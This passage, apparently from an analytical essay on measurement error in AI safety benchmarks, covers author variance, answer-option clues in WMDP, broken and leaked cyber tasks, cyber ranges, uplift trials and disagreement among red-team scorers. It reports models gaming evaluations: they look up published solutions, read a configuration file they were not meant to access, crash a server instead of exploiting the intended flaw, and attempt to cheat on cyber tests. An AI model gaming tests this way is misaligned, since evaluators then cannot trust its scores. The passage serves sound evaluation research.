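The author standard deviation of 0.10 is an assumption. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a similar median spread, 0.099, between the prompt sets of different safety benchmarks under the same scorer, though those prompt sets also differed in purpose. The margin for one author and 200 items would be about 12 points if the true standard deviation were 0.05, and about 30 points if it were 0.15. The more detailed the brief, the lower the standard deviation might be.

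An evaluator can replace the assumption with a measurement by recording who wrote each item. If every author writes the same number of items, the evaluator can compute the model's average score on each author's items, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of authors. The result is the standard error of the model's overall score, and it already includes both terms of the formula.

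More complicated designs need a mixed model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one that compares any number of language models, with questions and clusters of related questions as random effects. One author's items can form a cluster, just as several questions about one passage of text can. An analyst who specifies the random effects wrongly can reach the wrong conclusion about which models really differ, as happened in the paper's first attempt at a six-model comparison.

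A handful of authors gives only a rough estimate of how much authors vary, and the margin must allow for this too. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the evaluator already knows the variance. An evaluator who estimates it from ten authors should use about 2.26 instead, which widens the margin in the example from 9 points to 10. With eight authors, the margin grows from 10 points to 12. With two, the multiplier is 12.7 and the margin is almost 100 points, so the evaluator can find that those two authors differ but can conclude very little about authors in general. The variance between authors cannot be estimated from only one author.

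With so few authors, a mixed model may also estimate the author variance as zero or even negative, but this does not mean that the choice of author had no effect. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which separates the influence of models from that of measuring instruments, makes the same point about its own estimates, where a negative value means that the design could not distinguish the factor from noise.

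### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers handle problems of this kind with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The researcher first names the thing to be measured, such as a student's writing ability or a model's willingness to help with attacks. The next step is to list the facets, which are the kinds of conditions that could acceptably have been different, such as the question, its author, the scorer and the run. A G-study varies the facets and estimates how much variance comes from each one and from their combinations. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable a score would be with other numbers of questions, authors or scorers. The table of margins above is a small D-study based on assumed variances.

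The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the theory's two kinds of error for language models that grade written answers. Relative error includes only the variation that changes the ranking of whatever the researcher is measuring. Absolute error also includes variation that raises or lowers all scores together. An author who writes hard items lowers every model's score. This may not change the models' order, but it can put a dangerous model below a threshold. An evaluator who compares a score with a fixed threshold therefore has to use absolute error, which is never smaller than relative error and is usually larger.

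*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the method to AI safety tests, using five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks). It estimates a coefficient, between 0 and 1, for how well a combined safety score would reflect stable differences between the models. The estimate was 0.25, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, or from useless to very good. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks and worse on others. The paper concludes that its data do not support using one combined safety score in deployment decisions. Five models and four benchmarks are too few to estimate the coefficient well, and an evaluation with three or four authors would have similar trouble estimating the author variance.

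### When the items are not a random sample

The formula for authors treats them as random draws from a population of possible authors. In practice, evaluators choose authors they know or can hire, and the authors choose what to write. Psychologists have argued over whether random effects make sense when the sampling is not random.

The best-known case for using random effects more widely is Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2022). Yarkoni argued that a researcher's statistical model should cover the same range of situations as the claim they make in words. Psychologists routinely treat participants as random but leave out stimuli, tasks and laboratories, even when their conclusions extend to all of these. One of his examples was verbal overshadowing, in which people who describe a criminal's face in words become worse at recognising it. More than twenty laboratories repeated the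 experiment together, but they all used the same video of a robbery, so the project could measure the effect very precisely for that video but not show whether it would differ with another. When Yarkoni recalculated the uncertainty under various assumptions about how much unmeasured factors like this might matter, the intervals grew considerably.

Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips replied in *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability* that in many common designs the variation is systematic, so random effects are neither appropriate nor sufficient for a general conclusion. Researchers who pick examples by hand have reasons for their choices, and those reasons can affect the result. If every video in a study shows a clearly lit face because the researchers wanted usable footage, adding more such videos will not show whether the result holds for faces in the dark.

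Adding authors does not correct a bias they all share, as people who work for the same supplier or expect the same result may do. Suppose the model's true success rate across the target domain is 30%, but every available author tends to write easy items, and their long-run rates average 40%. With one author and 200 items, the 95% interval would be wide enough to include the true rate about 84% of the time. With ten authors and 20 items each, it would include the true rate only about 40% of the time, and with a hundred such authors, almost never. Each added author makes the estimate more precise, but it approaches 40% instead of 30%. A mixed model cannot detect the problem, because it has no data from authors who write differently.

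The fact that test authors are not a random sample does not justify the usual formula. An analysis that ignores differences between authors has the same bias, and its margin of error is also too small. Psychologists treat volunteers as a random sample too, though they aren't, and few would conclude that experiments should ignore differences between people. A margin that includes author variance is best read as a minimum, because it covers disagreement among authors like those who took part but not any bias they share.

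Evaluators can sometimes adjust for a systematic difference if they know what it is. Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in GSM-Symbolic's variants with those in the original questions and found that the variants' numbers were larger on average, although the benchmark's creators had said otherwise. Larger numbers can make arithmetic harder without requiring better reasoning. When the researchers included number size in their analysis, half of the remaining significant results disappeared. The random effect for each question had corrected the margin of error but could not have revealed this difference.

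## Faults that authors build into capability tests

A margin of error can't reveal faults in the test items. A model may answer a biology question correctly because the right option is the longest, or fail a hacking task because the author got a file name wrong. Researchers have measured several faults like these in tests of dangerous capabilities. Some make a model look more dangerous than it is, others less, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

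### Clues in the answer options

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts in these subjects wrote the questions, which ask about harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. Safety researchers often use the benchmark to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each.

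O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gave three language models the answer options from WMDP without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, while random guessing would have scored 25%. All three chose the right option for 405 questions, or 31.81% of the set. If they had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. The best-scoring model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended three months before WMDP came out.

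One clue to the correct answer is its length. Always picking the longest option gives the right answer 46% of the time, probably because authors add qualifications to make the correct answer defensible, which wrong options don't need. In a question about an enzyme that influenza viruses use to copy themselves, for example, the correct option reads like a textbook definition and the other three are short false statements.

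Wording is probably not the whole explanation, because a model that knows some biology can often spot the only true statement among four without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment gives some evidence of this. They trained one model on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats filtered out, then tested them all on WMDP-Bio. The table compares the ordinary model with one of the filtered ones.

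| WMDP-Bio questions | Number | Ordinary model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.79% | 41.16% |
| Guessable from the options | 405 | 73.33% | 56.79% |
| The rest | 868 | 43.20% | 33.87% |

Filtering biology out of the training data lowered accuracy by 16.5 points on the guessable questions and by 9.3 points on the rest. The 16.5-point drop suggests that answering the guessable questions took some knowledge of biology, since filtering should have made little difference if a feel for wording were enough. But the filtered model still got more than half of them right, which suggests that wording helped a good deal too.

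The 868 remaining questions form a repaired version of the test, WMDP-Bio Robust, on which the ordinary model scores almost 10 points lower than on the full set. O'Brien and colleagues also made a second version that doesn't display the options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. They excluded 197 questions that make sense only when the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, so their score of about 34% on the repaired multiple-choice test may partly reflect clues that the repair missed.

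Clues of this kind inflate scores. A company that uses the test to decide whether a model is dangerous may get a false alarm. A researcher who uses it to test a method for removing knowledge from a model may conclude that the method failed when the model was only using the clues to guess.

WMDP's cybersecurity questions seem to have the same problem, though the evidence is much weaker. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a model forget certain facts, then retrained it on different facts from the same field to see whether the forgotten ones came back. Of the 28 questions they examined closely, the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 on which retraining raised accuracy, and in one of the other seven. Some answers were also obvious from the question. For example, the correct answer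 to a question about the purpose of a software-testing tool's "max_len" setting was that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from the model relearning how to guess multiple-choice answers rather than recovering its knowledge of hacking.

### Answer format

Even without clues, the format of a question affects the score. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested a small model on WMDP-Bio and found that it answered 560 questions correctly. When they put the four options in all 24 possible orders, it answered only 172 questions correctly every time. This is a strict test, because a model could have the relevant knowledge and still get one order wrong. The usual correction for guessing, which assumes that the model picks at random whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer,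 reduces the original 560 to about 322. Depending on the scoring method, an evaluator could therefore report that this model had 44%, 25% or 14% of the knowledge tested.

The format can also change which model looks more capable. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model troubleshoots lab work with viruses. In the single-select version, the model picks one correct answer. In the multiple-response version, which SecureBio recommends, it gets credit only if it identifies every correct statement. This makes lucky guesses much rarer. With five options, a random guess would be right one time in five if exactly one option is correct, but one time in 31 if any combination of one or more could be.

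*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two OpenAI models' scores on the two versions. OpenAI had used the single-select version, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of its system card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. When SecureBio later ran the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

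Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning that better models could no longer score higher on it. Saturation at 59% would be surprising unless many of the remaining questions were faulty or unanswerable in that form. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy. If it does, the single-select version could cause a false alarm by giving both models higher scores than the harder version did, and false reassurance by hiding a nine-point improvement.

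Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-select score on this test without human scores. Reed and colleagues added the available baseline from expert virologists, but pointed out that the virologists had taken the harder multiple-response version. Comparing the two scores directly makes the model look better relative to the virologists than it would if both had taken the same version.

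An evaluator can eliminate option clues by asking for written answers. OpenAI did this with ProtocolQA, a public test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and Reed and colleagues praise the company for explaining the change clearly. But written answers have to be graded, and OpenAI used another language model to do this, which introduced a new source of error.

### What expert filtering removes

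Evaluators often ask experts to check each other's items and discard the bad ones. For TroubleshootingBench, the set of questions about faulty laboratory work described earlier, OpenAI collected more than 100 protocols from scientists. Wallace and colleagues explain that experts then checked the quality of each other's submissions and OpenAI manually cut the set to 52, discarding about half of the protocols.

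Some filtering was necessary because a scientist writing a question may leave out a step, or add a mistake that wouldn't cause the failure described. But a reviewer who has never used a procedure can't easily distinguish an error from an unfamiliar local habit. Reviewers are likely to reject questions on which competent specialists disagree. The test is meant to measure tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. Laboratories probably disagree most often about this kind of knowledge, so filtering could remove some of the best questions along with the worst.

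Filtering could raise the score substantially. If a model scored 48% on 52 accepted protocols and would have scored 30% on 48 rejected ones, its score on all 100 would have been 39%. The effect on the conclusion is harder to predict, because OpenAI compares models with scientists who answered the same questions. Experts can answer questions that other experts find reasonable, so filtering probably raises the human threshold as well. If it raises the human scores more than the model's, the model will look less capable relative to experts than it should.

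OpenAI also excluded anything available online. If a protocol came from a publication, its author had to change at least several steps. This stops a model from reciting a memorised answer. But a novice trying to do something dangerous would probably start from published instructions, which a model may know better, so in this respect the test is likely to understate how much a model could help.

Few protocols survive the filter, so scores also carry sampling error. Wallace and colleagues gave both people and models one question per protocol. With 52 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction, not counting differences between authors. An evaluator who kept the rejected protocols could at least run the model on them too and see whether the filter had changed the result.

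### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Most cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file, find a hidden string of text and submit it. Whoever writes the task must supply working software as well as a clear question. Mistakes in the software can make a capable model fail because a file is missing, or let a weak one succeed because a solution was left in the wrong folder.

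*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which several governments' AI institutes looked for faults like these. Institutes from the UK, the European Union and Australia tested two unnamed open models on 40 tasks from Cybench, a set drawn from professional hacking competitions, and 79 easier ones from InterCode. Each model attempted each task ten times. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered.

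In two alternatives to the standard instructions, the institutes told the models to reason more explicitly. On InterCode, the stronger model's success rate fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either alternative. The weaker model's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one and 50.8% with the other. On Cybench, no change exceeded 1.5 points. When they combined all the runs in one statistical model, they found no significant effect of the instructions. The choice of tasks mattered much more. With the standard instructions, the stronger model solved 67.5% of InterCode and 10.5% of Cybench.

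This is reassuring for evaluators who worry about the exact phrasing of their general instructions, at least for these two models. But the institutes did not rewrite the individual task descriptions, where an author's choices might matter more.

The institutes also searched the InterCode transcripts for signs that the virtual machines, the simulated computers that ran the tasks, had malfunctioned. They found such signs in 40% of the weaker model's failed attempts and 13% of the stronger one's. Both models failed one task in all 20 attempts. In the transcript the researchers examined, the model could not download a file it needed, although they could open the same file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the author told the model to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

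These percentages probably overstate how many successes were lost. A keyword search can flag harmless error messages, and Seah and colleagues point out that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, which they expect more capable models would have found. If so, broken tasks lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, and could make progress between models look faster than it is.

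Faults can also make a task look harder than it is. An automated scan of the transcripts found internet failures in almost all of about 40 hard tasks but in very few easy ones. A task counted as hard if the models succeeded less than half the time, so it could qualify just because part of it did not work.

Authors' mistakes have greatly affected the results of some tests. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models act as customer-service agents for an airline. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often leading models completed a task on all five attempts. Airline customer service is harmless, but people who write cyber tasks write the same kinds of instructions and scoring rules.

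Leaked solutions have the opposite effect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records for models that had succeeded by an unintended route. On Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, one in which o3 had, and none for the other models. Cybench took its tasks from past competitions, whose entrants often publish their solutions. In a separate incident, models found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that they were not meant to be able to read.

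In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a model must exploit a known software flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. CAISI found that the automatic scorer checked only for the effect, and that several models achieved it without using the flaw. In one case, GPT-4o overwhelmed the server until it stopped responding. Several models passed the same few tasks without using the flaw, which suggests that the fault lay in how the authors had built those tasks.

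When a model completes a task without exploiting the flaw the task was meant to test, whether the success should count depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can exploit that flaw, the score is too high. But an attacker who wants to shut down a server doesn't care how the model does it, so the same result may be good evidence of danger. Looking up a published solution is weaker evidence, because no walkthrough exists for a network that nobody has attacked before.

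The size of the error varies widely. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's tests, but NIST also cites a finding by the company Scale AI that models' scores on several benchmarks fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the answers.

Attempts to cheat are common even among recent models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found rates in cyber tests from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training methods matter more. NIST, by contrast, cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. Either way, an author who leaves a shortcut in a task should expect some models to look for it.

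When OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model on hacking challenges, it took precautions to stop the model from looking up solutions online. Wallace and colleagues had another model list the websites that contained solutions, then blocked those sites and any page that included a challenge's answer or distinctive name. They saw no cheating afterwards. Blocking too much could make a model look weaker than it would be in the hands of an attacker with full internet access, but the risk was small here because the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

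### How hard the builder makes the target

Testing a whole cyberattack requires a simulated network, called a cyber range. AISI says its experts build ranges from computers, services and weaknesses, arranged in a chain of steps that starts when the attacker first gets in. The builders therefore decide how difficult the attack will be.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences and has 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets evaluators see progress before any model reaches the end. But the builders had planted the route, so the test could not show whether a model would find a way into a network without a planted one.

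AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs.

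Two features of the range made the task easier than a real attack. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply that the model's success rate on this network is at least about 74%, but all twelve runs had the extra access.

These details matter because OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly by the difficulty of the target. A model can qualify by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a general goal. Somebody has to decide how well defended a simulated network must be to count as hardened. AISI says its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical. The result is strong evidence that the models can find their own way into a network, but weaker evidence that they can do so when people are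 monitoring it.

Leaving out a planted route makes a test more realistic, but it also makes failure harder to interpret. If the builders planted a route, they know that the task is possible, so a model that fails must lack some skill or have run out of time. Without one, the model might have failed because the network has no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was ambiguous until the Astra models succeeded.

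Even experienced builders find it hard to predict what a model will be able to do. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". In 2025 OpenAI instead overestimated what models could do. Wallace and colleagues used five ranges, four of which OpenAI had labelled easy and one medium, and no model solved any of them without hints. The ranges therefore couldn't show whether the altered gpt-oss was more or less capable than o3 at attacking networks.

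Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* allows a more direct check of builders' judgement. The company sorts its FrontierCyber challenges, which involve real software and hardware, into four difficulty levels. The table gives the percentage of challenges each model solved.

| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

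GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges. GPT-6 Astra did much better on Easy than on the other levels, but better on Hard than on Medium. Elite was the only label that matched the challenges' difficulty for both models. The levels may still differ in difficulty for people, as Irregular intended, but the results are further evidence, like NIST's on science questions, that authors' labels can be a poor guide to what is hard for models.

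### Whether scores predict anything outside the test

Even a test with none of the faults described so far can be a poor guide to real harm. The only way to find out is to compare its scores with something outside the test. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of SWE-Bench, a popular software engineering test in which models repair real programs and an automatic scorer checks the results. The study found that the programs' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed.

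In biology, the closest thing to an outside check is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a language model and compare how well they do. Two such trials came out in early 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial, run entirely on computers, in which novices worked through sets of difficult biology problems, sometimes for many hours. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have.

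*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices had several weeks in a real laboratory to attempt a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with language models (about four people) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success.

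Written tests probably predict only how much a model will help with written problems. Laboratory work also takes steady hands, practice and the ability to notice that something looks wrong, and a novice who doesn't notice a problem can't ask a model about it. Capability tests tend to leave these things out because they are hard to put into a question. If so, high scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test overstate how much a model would help a beginner in the laboratory.

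The laboratory trial is weak evidence for that conclusion, though. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. Participants used mid-2025 models, which are far less capable than current ones, so the result does not show what a novice could do with a late-2026 model. The organisers also chose a single series of tasks, so the trial has its own author effect.

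Neither trial directly tests whether a higher benchmark score means more help in the laboratory. A direct test would give groups of novices models with different scores and check whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better. A trial that compares one set of models with no model at all provides only one data point on the relationship between score and help.

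## How far red-team results depend on the prompts and who wrote them

Misuse evaluations usually report an attack success rate, but there is no answer key for calculating it. Someone has to decide which requests are harmful, which attacks to try and what counts as complying, and each choice can change the rate. Researchers measured several of these effects in 2026, but most of their studies changed more than one thing at a time. As a result, it is much clearer that the rates change easily than how much of the change is due to who wrote the prompts.

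### What an attack success rate estimates

The survival rate in a drug trial matters mainly as a guide to what will happen to future patients. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is also an estimate, and that evaluators often fail to say what it estimates. The quantity being estimated depends on the success criterion, the distribution of goals and the conditions. The success criterion determines which responses to a request would really be undesirable. The distribution of goals determines which harmful requests matter and how much weight each kind gets. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, knowledge and number of attempts.

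In practice, an evaluator replaces the success criterion with a scorer and the distribution of goals with a set of prompts. A hand-written set can fail to measure what was intended because the author's idea of a harmful request doesn't match the criterion, or because the mix of requests doesn't match the distribution. The prompts can't be representative if nobody has specified a distribution.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompts. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one on the same model, but it gave the new method 392 attempts per goal and the older one a single attempt.

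Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 harmful prompts from another published study and sent them to a small Llama 2 model without any attack. They tried each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The original study had reported 31% for the same model with one attempt per prompt, and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts per prompt. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the apparent benefit of well-written attacks could have come from repeated attempts.

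### Prompts that miss their target

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of five large companies. With a single attempt and no attack, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts overall and 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were extremely unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful. The set includes a request for tips on adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues found other prompts like it.

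They examined the ten prompts on political activities most closely, comparing each with OpenAI's policy. The policy forbids political campaigning and lobbying, including writing campaign material aimed at particular groups, and forbids inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. Complying would have been a clear violation for one prompt, a borderline case for seven, and clearly not a violation for two.

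The most common fault was asking whether the model could or would do something instead of asking it to do it. One prompt asked whether the model could assist in building an AI system for political lobbying. If the model says yes and outlines the steps, the scorer may count this as a successful attack even though the model has not lobbied anyone.

Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Only one of the ten prompts was a clear violation, so it can account for at most 10 percentage points of that rate. At least 70 points must have come from prompts that were borderline or harmless.

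The classification is one team's reading of a policy, and another team might classify some of the seven borderline prompts differently. The audit is strong evidence that one set of ten prompts did not test what it was meant to test, but because it does not compare authors, it can't show what rate another writer's ten prompts would have produced.

These faults also undermine comparisons between kinds of harm. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories, so a model may face much harder prompts in one category than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving it a novice test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. A higher attack success rate in one category may mean only that the prompt writer made milder requests there.

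One remedy is to multiply a model's compliance rate for each kind of request by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. An older Claude model complied with 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate, roughly a twofold difference. Requests about hate were also more common in a large sample of real conversations, so the expected frequency of a harmful answer was about six times as high for hate as for self-harm.

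Estimating the distribution of users' goals from ordinary traffic works for everyday harms but not well for catastrophic ones. Requests for help with a biological weapon are extremely rare in that traffic, and the few people who make them in earnest may try many times. For such risks, an evaluator has to get the distribution from a threat model, which depends on somebody's judgement.

### Swapping the prompts and swapping the scorer

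Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured the spread between scorers as well as the spread between prompt sets mentioned earlier. They took five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer. Thirteen open models answered all five sets of prompts, and each of the five scorers judged every answer. Because all the scorers judged the same answers, differences between their scores could not come from the models behaving differently on different runs.

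The measured rate of unsafe responses can depend heavily on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer classed 97% of responses to its prompts as unsafe, but other scorers gave very different figures for the same responses.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer, not a refusal | 45% |
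| HarmEval | A response that raises ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

A reader would conclude that the models were almost completely unprotected from the first row alone, but fairly safe from the last. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from analyses that had to distinguish between models, because it marked nearly everything as unsafe.

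Changing the scorer while keeping the prompts fixed moved the unsafe rate more than the reverse, with a median standard deviation across models of 0.155 compared with 0.099. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the difference suggestive. It was largest for models that had been altered to stop refusing or trained further for a specialist subject, and smaller for the standard models they started from. The models a company releases are more like the standard ones, so the scorer may matter only modestly more than the prompts in the most important cases.

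Part of the 0.099 standard deviation between sets is sampling error. If each set had 100 prompts and the true unsafe rate was 30%, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.046, which would leave about 0.088 for real differences. Some of the rest comes from differences in the teams' purposes and in how they selected prompts. All five teams started from company usage policies, but they had no common brief. The 0.099 therefore probably overstates how much unsafe rates would vary between authors who had the same detailed brief on harms of this kind.

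The prompts also affected how much the scorers disagreed. HarmEval kept prompts that an automatic classifier rated as highly toxic, and responses to these had an average standard deviation of 0.197 across scorers. StrongREJECT selected prompts with specific answers that could be checked, and the figure for these was 0.107. A hostile tone doesn't make it clear what a harmful answer would contain. Scorers disagreed most about borderline responses, such as a refusal that goes on to explain the subject, or an explanation of how data breaches expose private information. Vague requests make responses harder to score, so some apparent scoring error comes from the prompts.

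The choice of benchmark also changed the models' safety ranking, mostly in the middle. One of Google's Gemma models stayed among the three safest under every combination of prompts and scorer, and two models modified to stop refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. A model trained for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions. An evaluator can probably trust almost any of these benchmarks to identify a model with no safeguards, but not to decide between two ordinary models with similar scores.

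Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between their rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud and 0.78 for malware, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. People agree more readily on what counts as helping with fraud than on what counts as violating privacy. This is mildly encouraging for dangerous capability evaluations, which mostly concern concrete acts, but the study did not include dedicated tests of biological or advanced cyber misuse. Scoring such tests may also require experts who can tell whether a model's instructions would work.

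### Scorers that treat models differently

A scorer that is too strict or too lenient with every model changes the level of the results but may leave their order alone. A scorer that makes different mistakes on different models can create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a test with one attempt per goal:

expected attack success rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

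The hit rate is the share of truly harmful responses that the scorer marks as harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. Suppose two models each comply with half of the requests. The scorer has a hit rate of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 on the first model's responses, so it is expected to mark 46% of them as harmful. Its rates on the second model's responses are 0.90 and 0.30, so it is expected to mark 60% of them as harmful. The scorer is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors make the two models look different.

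One research team noticed that its scorers often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance, which rarely happened with other models. The team also used two scorers to measure how often its attack succeeded on two later Claude models. A rule-based program gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The attack's author and the harmful goals were the same in both cases, but the scorers ranked the two models' safety in opposite order.

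*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight scorers on identical outputs and found that the choice of scorer and cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. The experiment used only two models and one set of English prompts. The paper also reviewed 76 studies of red-teaming and found that researchers often took their success criterion from an earlier dataset, classifier or set of scoring instructions without stating it. Many studies can therefore inherit one group's idea of harm through a scorer, even when they use new prompts.

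Changing a question's format can also change the scorer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. A program read the letter chosen in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the written answers, so the gap combines a change in the models' behaviour with a change in scoring. On items about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the independent answer 42% of the time in the multiple-choice version and 75% in the open-ended one. GPT-5.2 went from 57% to 60%, so the ranking of the two models reversed.

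Simple mistakes in scoring software can change results more than either effect. While testing two commercial agent frameworks, the study's author found an apparent gap of 48 points between them. When a response contained no clearly marked answer, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so it read the word "I" as a choice of option I. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. The author had checked the main results under many combinations of analytic choices, but found this fault only by reading the raw outputs.

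### Changing only the instructions

People who write attack prompts work from instructions that someone also had to write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied greatly. Some were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named a specific risk and defined it at length.

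To measure the effect, the researchers took the instructions from five real red-team exercises, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three domains of risk (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them by a fixed procedure. The researchers sent all 4,500 attacks to each of five target models and got usable results from 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts. A single scorer judged every response.

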